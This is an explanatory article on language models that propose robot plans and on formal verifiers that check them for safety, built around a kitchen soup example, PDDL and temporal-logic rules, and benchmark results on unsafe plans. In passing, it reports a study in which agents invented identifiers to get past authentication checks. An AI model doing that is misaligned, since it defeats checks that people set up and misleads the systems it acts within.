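# Language models that propose plans and verifiers that check and score their safety

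## How the loop works and why a language model needs a checker

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. For decades, researchers used specialised search programs for this, which need a complete formal description of the problem. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can write a plan directly from a request in everyday language. Robotics researchers now use them to break a job into steps, which a lower-level controller carries out by moving the robot's arm or wheels. However, a plan that looks plausible can still be dangerous, for example by causing a house fire. One remedy is to add a verifier between the model and the robot, which checks each plan before anything moves and rejects those that break a rule.

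### The loop and its parts

The loop begins with a task consisting of a starting situation, a goal and some rules. A language model, the proposer, writes a candidate plan. The verifier traces the plan step by step and returns a verdict (pass or fail), a score, or a diagnosis of what went wrong. If the plan passes, the system releases it to the controller. If it fails, the system asks the proposer for another plan, usually adding the verifier's objection to the prompt. This repeats until a plan passes or the permitted attempts run out. If no plan passes, the machine needs a conservative fallback, such as staying where it is.

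A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, limited to the facts that matter for the task. An *action* turns one state into another. It has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the plan and the check extend, measured in steps for a household robot or seconds for a car.

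The *world model* describes how actions change states. In symbolic planning, it is usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes the two parts of a PDDL model: a domain file, which defines the types of object, their possible relationships and the available actions, and a task file, which lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A simulator can also model how actions change states, using code instead of logic.

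In symbols, write *M* for the world model, *s*₀ for the starting state and *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ for the actions. Each action produces the next state:

*s*ᵢ = *M*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, …, *n*

The plan is *feasible* if every action's preconditions hold in the state just before it and the last state, *s*ₙ, satisfies the goal. Safety is an additional condition that the specification must state.

A *sound verifier* never passes a plan that breaks the specification under its world model. But if its model of a kitchen omits the second burner, it can pass a plan that leaves that burner on. Soundness also doesn't help produce a good plan. Finding one whenever one exists is a separate property, *completeness*, which in this loop depends on the proposer.

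The check covers only the plan, so a robot can follow a good plan and still spill the soup. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) divide safety into three layers, which are planning, the choice of movements by a learned policy, and physical execution. They warn that improving one layer does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

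### A kitchen robot and a pot of soup

Suppose a robot must heat some soup and carry it to the dining room. Four facts make up the state: which room the robot is in, where the pot is, whether the soup is hot, and whether the stove is on. At the start, the robot is in the kitchen, the pot of cold soup is on the counter, and the stove is off. The goal is hot soup on the dining table. The only safety rule is that the stove must be off whenever the robot is out of the kitchen.

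Here are two plans, with the state of the stove after each step.

| Step | Plan A | Stove | Plan B | Stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the pot on the stove | Off | Put the pot on the stove | Off |
| 2 | Switch the stove on | On | Switch the stove on | On |
| 3 | Wait until the soup is hot | On | Wait until the soup is hot | On |
| 4 | Pick up the pot | On | Switch the stove off | Off |
| 5 | Go to the dining room | On: rule broken | Pick up the pot | Off |
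| 6 | Put the pot on the table | On: rule broken | Go to the dining room | Off |
| 7 | (plan has ended) | | Put the pot on the table | Off |

Both plans are feasible. Each action in Plan A can be carried out in order, and the soup arrives hot. A verifier that tested only for success would pass Plan A, and might even score it higher because it is one step shorter. A verifier that includes the stove rule rejects it at step 5 and can report that the robot left the kitchen with the stove on.

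Suppose Plan C follows Plan A to the end, then sends the robot back to switch off the stove. Its final state breaks no rule, but the stove was on unattended while the robot was away. The verifier has to check every state along the way to catch this. The horizon also matters, because Plan A breaks no rule in its first four steps and a check that stopped there would let it through.

### Plans that work and plans that are safe

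In April 2026, Zhang, Qu and colleagues published the largest measurement so far of how often a language model writes Plan A, in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks built from household-robot datasets, a database of social norms and records of injuries treated in American emergency departments. A language model turned this material into formal planning problems, automated planners confirmed that each had both a safe and an unsafe solution, and human reviewers threw out about a third of what remained.

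One example is the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The request is harmless, so a filter that screens instructions would let it through, but the actions chosen to carry it out can be dangerous. Putting the knife on the table achieves the goal but leaves the knife within the child's reach, while opening a drawer, putting the knife inside and closing the drawer achieves it safely.

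To score such choices without a human or another language model as judge, the researchers compile each task twice. The model is given the basic version, which contains the starting state, the goal and the available actions. The second version adds a danger counter, *d*, which starts at zero. Some actions have a danger condition, and the counter goes up if that condition holds when the action happens. A plan counts as safe only if it is feasible and *d* is still zero at the end. In the soup example, "go to the dining room" would be such an action and "the stove is on" its condition. Plan A would finish with *d* = 1, and so would Plan C, because switching the stove off later does not lower the counter.

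The model is given facts, such as a child standing near the table, but has to infer which combinations of fact and action count as dangerous.

The main results come from a hard split of 1,044 tasks, which Zhang and colleagues chose because a panel of seven models had done badly on them. The failure rates are therefore higher than they would be on a random sample of the benchmark. They ran 23 models on these tasks. Five were proprietary: GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview and Claude-Sonnet-4.5. The other 18 were open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

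Gemini-3-Pro-Preview was the best planner, failing to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced a dangerous plan on 28.3%. The body of the paper also gives a figure of 28.7%, which is the share of tasks without a safe plan and includes the 0.4% without a valid one. The table shows selected results as percentages of tasks.

| Model | Feasible | Feasible and safe | Safety intention |
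|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 99.5 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 93.0 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5 | 21.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 41.4 |

The last column shows safety intention, the share of a model's plans that trigger no danger condition when the validator forces every action's preconditions to be true. This measure is needed because a model that cannot plan at all never produces a safe working plan, so it looks unsafe when it may only be bad at planning.

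Among the 18 open models, feasibility rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, while safety intention rises by only 4.5. Bigger models therefore finish more tasks safely mainly because they finish more tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe the safe rate as roughly equal to feasibility times safety intention, and a regression across all 23 models fits with an R² of 0.99. However, the product overestimates the safe rate in the middle of the range. For Llama-3.1-405B, it predicts about 27%, but the measured rate is 21.6%. The product is more useful for seeing which of the two abilities limits a model than for forecasting its safe rate.

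Three proprietary reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview) have clearly higher safety intention than the rest, between 71% and 81%. Their training presumably explains the difference, but their developers have not disclosed enough to tell how. Reasoning alone does not seem to explain it, since turning on DeepSeek's thinking mode raised its feasibility by almost 48 points, yet its safety intention in that mode was only 57%.

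The typical DESPITE task takes about five actions, and its safe plan takes one more than its unsafe plan, like the extra step of switching off the stove. Models were worse at writing safe plans that needed more additional actions. Irrelevant actions, which are plentiful in a real kitchen, also made plans less safe. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 of them to a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still produced feasible plans almost every time, but its safety score fell by 22.9 points.

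These figures are limited evidence about the loop because Zhang and colleagues tested models working alone, with no verifier to send plans back. They note that combined systems may behave differently. The models are also no longer the newest. The researchers accessed the proprietary ones in November 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released successors, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

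The models may have planned unsafely because they did not know the rules, such as the one about the stove. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether a model that has read the rules obeys them. Its benchmark has 243 household tasks in larger scenes, which average 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. A text-based simulator checks each plan during execution and at the end, and counts a stove burner left on as a hazard. With ordinary prompting, Gemini-3-pro finished 93% of the tasks but only 36% safely. Written safety guidelines and worked examples of safe plans raised the safe share to 76%, and having the model review its own plan raised it to 78%. No other model's safe share exceeded 64%.

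Telling the model the rules helps a great deal, but more than a fifth of the tasks still end up unsafe or unfinished. In that best setting, 62% of Gemini's unsafe runs failed because of the state the plan left the house in, a category that includes leaving a burner on after the soup has been taken off it.

When asked to judge actions one at a time, the same model caught 99% of the unsafe ones. A model can evidently recognize an action as unsafe and still include it in a long plan. This supports adding a separate checking step, but it is weaker support for using another language model as the checker, since Gemini also labelled 23% of the safe actions unsafe.

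### From generate-and-test to LLM-Modulo

Generate-and-test, in which one component guesses and another checks, is among the oldest methods in artificial intelligence. Dendral, a Stanford project of the 1960s, used it to work out the structure of unknown organic molecules. The program generated candidate structures and compared the mass spectrum each would produce with the measured one. The method could tolerate many wrong candidates because the test was reliable.

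Planning researchers built the test half of the loop to referee their international competition. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the program, which checked several thousand plans in the third contest. VAL reads a PDDL description and a plan, simulates the plan, and reports it as valid if every step can happen and the final state satisfies the goal. It can also handle quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a spacecraft's battery, which must not fall below a minimum at any point during an action. Howey and colleagues then added repair advice. In a space operations project, human planners wrote a plan, VAL reported the flaws and suggested fixes, and the planners tried again. The loop described above works the same way, with a language model in place of the human planners.

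Program synthesis, the automatic writing of code, developed a stricter version of the loop. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006) presented a language in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* in which a programmer leaves holes in a program and separately specifies what it should do. A synthesizer fills the holes, and a verifier looks for an input on which the completed program fails. Any such input, called a counterexample, becomes a constraint on the synthesizer's next attempt. The system completed the hardest part of an implementation of the AES cipher in about an hour. Solar-Lezama (2012) reports in *Program Sketching* that this method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, also handles scientific programs and concurrent data structures.

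In that work, the synthesizer is a logical solver, so it cannot repeat a mistake that a counterexample has ruled out. A language model can still repeat the mistake, even with the counterexample in its prompt. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that the method needs only a checker that produces counterexamples, not one that can declare a candidate correct. When a plan passes this weaker kind of checker, the checker has found no faults but has not proved that there are none.

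Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University brought these ideas to language models in *Position* (2024). They argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but are excellent sources of guesses. In their proposed design, LLM-Modulo, the model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan, which a bank of critics then examines. Hard critics check that the plan is correct, meaning that each action is possible, the timing works and there are enough resources. VAL or a simulator can serve as a hard critic. Soft critics judge style and preference, and the group allows language models in this role because mistakes there matter less.

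Critics often need the plan in their own format, so a reformulator, usually the same language model, translates it. If the plan passes all the hard critics, the system can output it. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' feedback into one prompt, and the model generates another plan. The feedback can range from "try again" to a full list of errors with suggested repairs.

People stay out of this inner cycle. A domain expert helps write the world model once per domain, with drafts from the language model, and the end user helps complete the specification once per problem. The group leaves people out of the cycle because constant prompting would take too much of their time, and because a person who keeps nudging the model may end up solving the problem for it without noticing.

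Soundness is guaranteed by the hard critics, while completeness depends on the model. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a later evaluation in four scheduling domains, states that a system with a complete set of sound verifiers can never output a wrong answer. This follows from the definition, but it holds only if the set is complete. If no critic checks for stove hazards, for example, the system doesn't protect against them.

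In early results on Blocks World, a classic test in which a robot arm stacks blocks, feedback from the verifier VAL raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. When the names of the actions and objects were scrambled, success reached only about 10%. The verifier was just as good in both versions, but the model could not produce enough plausible guesses for it to approve.

A conventional planner would be the sensible choice for the soup errand, and Kambhampati and colleagues concede that it may be orders of magnitude more efficient than using a language model on problems it can handle. They argue for using a language model on problems that no single solver accepts, either because the request is vague or because the constraints are spread over several checkers, each of which can confirm only that a plan passes its own checks.

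Newer results contradict the premise that language models cannot plan. In the tests behind the 2024 paper, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of 97% for Gemini-3-flash on four datasets from PlanBench, a test suite on which earlier models did poorly. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new, much harder tasks, while the best conventional planner they ran solved 234 and GPT-3.5 had solved none.

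The argument about guarantees still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of those tasks unsolved and the conventional planner left 126, but when a sound planner fails it returns no plan, whereas a language model may return one that looks fine and does not work. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found this in o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which offered an incoherent plan more often than not when a problem had no solution. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed.

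Even that would not have protected the kitchen, because Plan A executes without error and delivers hot soup, so it meets VAL's definition of a valid plan. VAL can reject the plan only after someone has added the stove rule to the description it reads.

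## Writing down what counts as safe

Written in English, the stove rule is that the stove must be off whenever the robot is out of the kitchen. A verifier needs the rule in an unambiguous notation that uses only facts the world model tracks. Some notations attach a rule to a single action, some apply rules to the whole sequence of states, and some can handle temperatures, distances and deadlines.

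### Rules inside a planning model

The simplest place for a rule is in an action's preconditions. In basic PDDL, an action *a* comes with three sets of facts: pre(*a*), which must hold beforehand, add(*a*), which the action makes true, and del(*a*), which it makes false. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, write the effect of an action on a state *s* as

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

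The new state is the old state with the deleted facts removed and the added facts included. To encode the stove rule, a modeller adds "the stove is off" to the preconditions of "go to the dining room". Plan A then fails at step 5, which any PDDL checker can detect.

The drawback is that the modeller has to find every action that could break the rule. If the robot can also leave by the back door, or switch the burner on over the home network from another room, each of those actions needs its own precondition. This method also treats forbidden actions as impossible, so the checker would report Plan A as infeasible, although nothing physically stops the robot from walking out.

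PDDL3, an extension that Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long described in 2006, lets the modeller state the rule once for the whole plan:

```
(:constraints
  (always (or (robot-in kitchen) (not (stove-on)))))
```

In PDDL3, the `always` keyword can require that in every state, either the robot is in the kitchen or the stove is off. Other keywords require a condition to hold at some point (`sometime`), before another condition (`sometime-before`) or by a deadline (`within`). PDDL3 also has preferences, which a plan may break in exchange for a penalty in its score. If a modeller enters a safety rule as a preference, the planner may therefore return a plan that breaks the rule.

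### The stove rule in temporal logic

The PDDL3 keywords are close relatives of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. LTL takes ordinary logic and adds operators for time, chiefly **G** ("always", from "globally"), **F** ("eventually", from "finally") and **U** ("until"). In LTL, the stove rule is

**G**(stove_on → in_kitchen)

- **G** means that whatever is inside the brackets must hold at every moment.
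- "stove_on" is a fact that is either true or false in each state.
- The arrow means "if … then". It fails only when the left side is true and the right side is false.
- "in_kitchen" is true when the robot is in the kitchen.

The formula means that, at every moment, if the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen. The English rule starts with the robot's absence instead of the stove, but both forbid the stove being on while the robot is out of the kitchen.

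Pnueli's logic describes infinite runs, but a plan is finite. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of how researchers specify, verify and enforce safety for language-model agents, therefore defines plan safety with a finite version of LTL. For a plan that passes through the states *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ, **G**φ holds if φ is true in every state, and **F**φ holds if φ is true in at least one. In Plan A, the stove is on at step 5 and the robot is not in the kitchen, so the implication is false at that step and the **G** formula is false for the plan. In Plan B, the stove is off from step 4 onward, so the left side of the implication is false and the formula holds wherever the robot goes.

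Many hazards involve quantities. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, compares continuously changing signals with thresholds and attaches time intervals to the operators. Let *d* be the robot's distance from the stove in metres and *p* the burner's power in watts. Then

**G**(*d* > 3 → **F**[0,30] (*p* = 0))

means that whenever the robot is more than three metres away, the burner's power must reach zero within the next 30 seconds. This rule is more lenient than the original, since it allows a short absence with the burner on. Because STL compares numbers, a checker can also compute how narrowly a plan passes or fails, which is useful for scoring.

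### Safety rules and goals

A *safety property* is a rule that a finite run can permanently break. Plan C fails because the robot stands in the dining room with the stove on, and no later action, including going back, can undo that violation. A checker can stop at the violation and return the first five steps as a counterexample.

A goal, by contrast, such as "the hot soup eventually reaches the table", or **F**(soup_hot ∧ pot_on_table), may not yet be true after five steps but could still become true. If the run could go on forever, no finite beginning would prove that the goal had failed. Logicians call such a goal a liveness property. Because a plan ends, the checker can determine at the last state whether the goal was met. PDDL is slightly stricter than **F** because it requires the goal to hold in the final state. A robot that served the soup and then carried it back to the kitchen would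 satisfy the **F** formula but not the PDDL goal.

Adding a deadline turns a goal into a safety property, because a finite run can then break the rule. For example, if the soup must arrive within ten minutes, a run breaks the rule once ten minutes pass without soup.

A specification needs both kinds of condition, because a robot that never moves obeys the stove rule but completes no tasks. Dantas and colleagues combine them in the safe success rate, the fraction of all tasks completed correctly by a plan that satisfies the safety property. A system that blocks dangerous actions but rarely finishes its tasks scores low.

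### Well-formed and wrong

Few people who might own a kitchen robot can write these formulas, so researchers have language models translate rules from everyday English. The verifier immediately reports an error if a translation's syntax is wrong, but if only the meaning is wrong, it enforces a different rule without reporting an error.

The table shows the correct stove rule and three well-formed mistranslations, with the verdict each would give on the three plans for the soup.

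| Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G**(stove_on → in_kitchen) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| stove_on → in_kitchen | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **G**(¬in_kitchen → **F** ¬stove_on) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **G**(¬stove_on → ¬in_kitchen) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The second formula is missing its **G**. Without a time operator, an LTL formula applies only to the first state. The condition holds there if the stove is off, so the verifier passes Plan A and every other plan that starts with the stove off. The third formula has an extra **F**. It means that whenever the robot is out, the stove must eventually be off, so the verifier passes Plan C. The last formula reverses the "if" and the "then" (¬ means "not"). All three plans fail it because the robot starts in the kitchen with the stove off.

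Users would notice the last mistake within minutes because the robot would refuse to cook, but the missing **G** would go unnoticed until something burned, since safe plans would still pass.

Real translations contain the same kinds of error. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) records 137 errors in a set of failed LTL translations, some of which had several. Only 2 of the errors concerned syntax. In 32 cases the model had left out part of the requirement, and in 18 a time operator was missing. In 23 the formula could be true when the system had violated the requirement, which would produce false acceptances.

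*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which draws on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, calls such translations "silent failures". In one example, GPT-4o's formula required a navigation system to produce one of four outputs immediately, while the correct formula let it do so eventually. GPT-4o's formula would reject acceptable behaviour, so translation errors can make a specification too strict as well as too permissive.

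Sometimes the English rule is ambiguous. "The stove must be off when the robot leaves the kitchen" could apply only to the moment of leaving or to the whole absence. *LTLGuard* (2026) points out that some evaluations accept only the reading an expert had in mind and count any other plausible reading as a mistake, so part of the measured error rate is disagreement about what the sentence means. The ambiguity still matters for safety, because the verifier enforces one reading regardless of which one the user meant.

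### How often translations are wrong

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Their main evidence comes from Planetarium, a 2024 study by Zuo and colleagues, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL were semantically correct on one benchmark. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without examples, and Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model that Zuo and colleagues had fine-tuned on the task, scored 34.2%.

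Planetarium contains 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problems from three classic domains (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles). Two PDDL files can describe the same problem even if they name their objects differently or leave different obvious facts unstated, so comparing their text is not enough. Zuo and colleagues convert the initial state and the goal of each file into a graph, fill in facts that must be true in every reachable goal state, and test whether the two graphs match. A parser could read 96.1% of the files GPT-4o wrote and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

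There are good reasons not to apply this figure to safety rules. The models received a domain file that already defined each action's preconditions and effects, and they wrote only the starting state and the goal. Dantas and colleagues warn that such errors could lead a verifier to rely on wrong preconditions, but the benchmark did not test whether models write preconditions correctly. *PDDLCoder* (2026) sets the harder task of inferring the preconditions and effects. Many of the models' failures on Planetarium were also rather technical. The models kept adding object types to domains that have none, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error.

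Newer models do much better on a narrower job. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to translate goals for testing video games. Colleagues at their company, most of whom had no experience of PDDL, wrote the goals in plain English. The models handled between 92% (GPT-4.1) and 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of 90 cases correctly.

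Half of those goals could not be expressed in the domain, and the correct response was to report that. Each model wrote a goal anyway in two to four of these 45 cases. A kitchen robot would face this problem if its world model had no fact for whether the stove is on. The correct response would be to report that the stove rule can't be written with the available facts, because a formula built from the nearest one would be worse than no formula.

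The review rates the certainty of the 24.8% to 34.2% claim as Very Low, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially. This is the lowest level on GRADE, a scale from clinical medicine whose levels are High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Of the review's nine principal claims, seven are rated Very Low and two Moderate. One of the Moderate claims is that translations into LTL have correct syntax more than 90% of the time. For correct meaning, the review reports only a range of 44.4% to 86.11%, from a single tool.

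The selection of studies has weaknesses too. In May 2026, Dantas and colleagues searched six databases with eight search strings and found 71 distinct records. One reviewer excluded 24 after reading the titles and abstracts, then read the other 47 in full and excluded 9 more, leaving 38 studies.

In September, three of the review's authors repeated the search and screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). But the new search found only 13 of the original 38 studies, and all three raters agreed on 11 relevant papers that the review had missed. They also judged three of the included studies out of scope because these translate English into temporal logic without any agent that plans. Those three studies supply much of the review's evidence on temporal-logic translation. The review's conclusion that translation is a weak point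 agrees with the other studies here, but its percentages are a poor guide to how well a current model would translate a safety rule.

### Catching a bad translation

Software can screen out some bad formulas without checking them against what the user meant. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) runs each formula through Spot, a program for manipulating temporal logic, to check that the formula has correct syntax, that some run could satisfy it, and that it is not trivial. These checks take little compute, but the stove rule without its **G** would pass all of them, because some runs satisfy it and others do not.

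In back-translation, a second model turns the formula into English, and a judge compares the result with the original instruction. An accurate back-translation of the faulty stove rule would read "if the stove is on at the start, the robot is in the kitchen at the start", which is obviously not what the user asked for. Another method is to translate the same instruction several times and check whether the resulting formulas agree. The comparison should use logical equivalence, so that "if the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen" and "the stove is off or the robot is in the kitchen" count as the same answer.

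*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods. GPT-5.2 writes the back-translation, and GPT-5.4 scores its agreement with the instruction on logical structure, time operators, time limits and overall meaning. The system also samples five translations and measures the share that fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas. It averages the two results to get a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

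For each score, the researchers measured the chance that a random wrong translation is rated more suspicious than a random right one. On STL instructions that GPT-5.2 had translated, back-translation reached 0.634, repeated translation 0.655 and the combination 0.706, modest improvements over the 0.5 expected from guessing. In SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations between objects, the combination reached 0.920 with a specially trained translator.

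Comparing repeated translations doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. The five STL translations were wrong 77.8% of the time when they disagreed, and still wrong 37.5% of the time when they agreed.

SCP-NL2TL then uses the score to decide whether to return a formula or abstain. The user chooses a risk budget α, the highest acceptable chance that a translation is both wrong and accepted. The researchers take *n* translations whose correctness they know and pick the most permissive threshold for which

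(*L* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *L* is the number of wrong translations that the threshold would accept. With 600 examples and a budget of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 59 errors. If new instructions resemble the calibration examples, the expected rate of accepted errors stays within the budget. The mathematics is called conformal risk control, and it needs no assumptions about how the translator works.

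The translator got 48% of the STL translations wrong. At a 10% budget, the system accepted 34.7% of the translations. The 10% is a share of all instructions, including those on which the system abstained, so the guarantee would still hold if nearly three in ten of the accepted formulas were wrong. The guarantee is also an average over many instructions, so it does not assure that any particular one, such as the stove rule, is translated correctly.

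GPT-5.2 made even more errors on LTL, where the system could not certify a 10% budget and abstained on everything. In SpaTiaL, the system accepted 88.9% at the same budget.

The guarantee weakens when instructions differ from those used for calibration. When Wang and colleagues calibrated the system on STL formulas of medium complexity and tested it on the most complex ones, accepted errors rose to 12.3% of all instructions. A filter that rejects unfamiliar instructions reduced this to 7.6%. A filter cannot fix ambiguous instructions, and the researchers found 114 instructions in the benchmark that appear with conflicting reference formulas.

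A planner can provide feedback on a translation into PDDL. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pass each problem file to a validator and a planner, and return any error messages to the model for up to five rounds. If the file for a delivery problem omits a road between two towns, for example, the planner finds no route and the model adds the road. In tests on 1,000 problems, this feedback raised the share of readable files that the planner could solve by 0.6 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Training the models on examples beforehand usually raised it far more. For Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the share from 9.7% to 80.1%, and adding feedback raised it to 80.7%.

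The loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan, so it is a poor test of safety rules. Leaving out a safety rule makes a problem easier to solve, so the omission doesn't cause an error. A rule that is too strict can leave the problem without a solution, and the model may then respond to the error message by loosening the rule.

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured how far a file that passes such checks can differ from the intended problem. Their repair loop adds a language-model critic that compares the file with the English description. With GPT-4.1-mini on 60 Planetarium problems, up to two rounds of repair raised the share of accepted files from 33% to 50% and the share with the right meaning from 18% to 27%. On three other domains, repair lowered the share that matched the reference from 67% to 57%.

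The gap was widest on problems with durations and numerical quantities. Given a worked example, the loop accepted 73% of files, but only 7% matched the reference. The comparison is strict, so a file that doesn't match may still be usable. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

The researchers checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files it had accepted misrepresented the task, and 8 of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. The sample is small, but the result gives little reason to let a language model on its own approve a safety rule.

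Human review is the remaining option, but little evidence supports it. The 44.4% to 86.11% accuracy range for LTL comes from nl2spec, a tool that asks users to resolve ambiguous phrases. Accuracy depended on how users resolved them, and even in the best case about one formula in seven was wrong.

Dantas and colleagues recommend treating a specification like software, with version control, tests and peer review. Tests seem especially practical because the reviewer doesn't need to be able to read logic. Someone who knows only that Plan B is safe and that Plans A and C are not could test a proposed stove rule on all three, and would catch every mistranslation in the table above.

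### Hazards without a rule

Suppose the translation is perfect and the robot follows Plan B. It switches off the stove, carries the pot to the dining room and puts it on the table, where a toddler can reach the handle. The verifier correctly passes the plan under its specification, which contains no rule about toddlers.

Adding the rule requires a change to the world model as well as a new formula. The state in the soup example consists of four facts, none of them about a child. Someone has to add a fact about the child, and the robot has to be able to detect whether it is true. Kim and colleagues count omitted constraints as a separate safety problem from hazardous instructions and goals that the robot misunderstands, because an otherwise sensible plan can be dangerous when the specification leaves something out.

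The same gap appears in the tests researchers use to judge robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed runs by OpenRUA, a system in which coding agents program robots. In about a quarter of those failures, the test required something the instruction had not mentioned or contradicted the instruction. These tests covered conditions for success, which people usually write more carefully than a list of everything that must not happen.

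Rules can also be missing across a whole field. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems that verify or enforce safety, several of them for agents that use software tools. Six had no rule that identifiers supplied by the agent, such as a customer's account number, must be genuine, and the seventh covered this only partly. In one study, agents did invent identifiers to get past authentication checks.

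Missing rules can come from accident records, such as those behind the DESPITE benchmark. Dantas and colleagues suggest extracting rules from regulations and records of past runs, but say this work is at an early stage. These sources mostly cover hazards that somebody has already met. For a new machine in an unfamiliar home, an expert still has to imagine what could go wrong, and the review lists the cost of that work among the field's open problems.

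## Checking a plan against a formal model

Once the actions and rules are in a formal language, a program can check a plan before the robot moves. A fixed list of actions can unfold in only one way, so the checker follows it from start to finish. Checking is harder when the plan has tests and loops, because the checker has to cover every way the plan could unfold.

### Validating a fixed sequence

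Suppose the modeller has put the stove rule into the preconditions for leaving the kitchen:

```
(:action go-to-dining-room
  :precondition (and (robot-in kitchen) (not (stove-on)))
  :effect (and (not (robot-in kitchen))
               (robot-in dining-room)))
```

VAL, the validator from the planning competitions, starts from the initial state and applies each action in turn if its preconditions hold. The table shows the state after each step of Plan A.

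| Step | Action | Preconditions | Robot | Pot | Soup | Stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | Kitchen | Counter | Cold | Off |
| 1 | Put the pot on the stove | Robot in kitchen, pot on counter: met | Kitchen | Stove | Cold | Off |
| 2 | Switch the stove on | Robot in kitchen, stove off: met | Kitchen | Stove | Cold | On |
| 3 | Wait until the soup is hot | Pot on stove, stove on: met | Kitchen | Stove | Hot | On |
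| 4 | Pick up the pot | Robot in kitchen, pot on stove: met | Kitchen | Held | Hot | On |
| 5 | Go to the dining room | Robot in kitchen, stove off: not met | | | | |

Step 5 has no resulting state because the action cannot happen in this model. VAL stops there, reports which action failed and when, and gives repair advice, which here is to make "stove-on" false. It doesn't work out how to do that. Plan B completes all seven steps and reaches the goal.

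If the modeller instead writes the rule as a PDDL3 `always` constraint, VAL can compute the state after step 5 and reports a broken rule there rather than an impossible action.

This kind of check takes little compute. If a plan has *n* actions and each involves at most *k* facts, the validator does roughly *n* × *k* lookups and updates, so checking even a thousand-step plan takes a fraction of a second. Finding a plan is much harder. Deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete even in basic PDDL, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

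But VAL checks only one run of the plan. Step 3, "wait until the soup is hot", is a single action that always works, because the domain file lists hot soup as its effect. A real robot would read a thermometer, wait, and read it again. If the burner were broken, the robot might wait forever. A plan that allows for this needs a loop, and VAL's list of actions cannot include one.

### Plans that are programs

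Language models often write robot plans as short programs, usually in Python, that call the robot's functions. Each yes-or-no condition can double the number of paths through the program, so ten conditions in a row give up to 1,024 paths, and a loop can add paths without limit. Trial runs cover only some of these paths.

Model checking, which computer scientists developed in the early 1980s, explores states instead of runs. If two runs reach the same state, the same things can happen next in both, so the checker needs to examine that state only once. This helps with loops that may repeat forever, because they often pass through only a few states.

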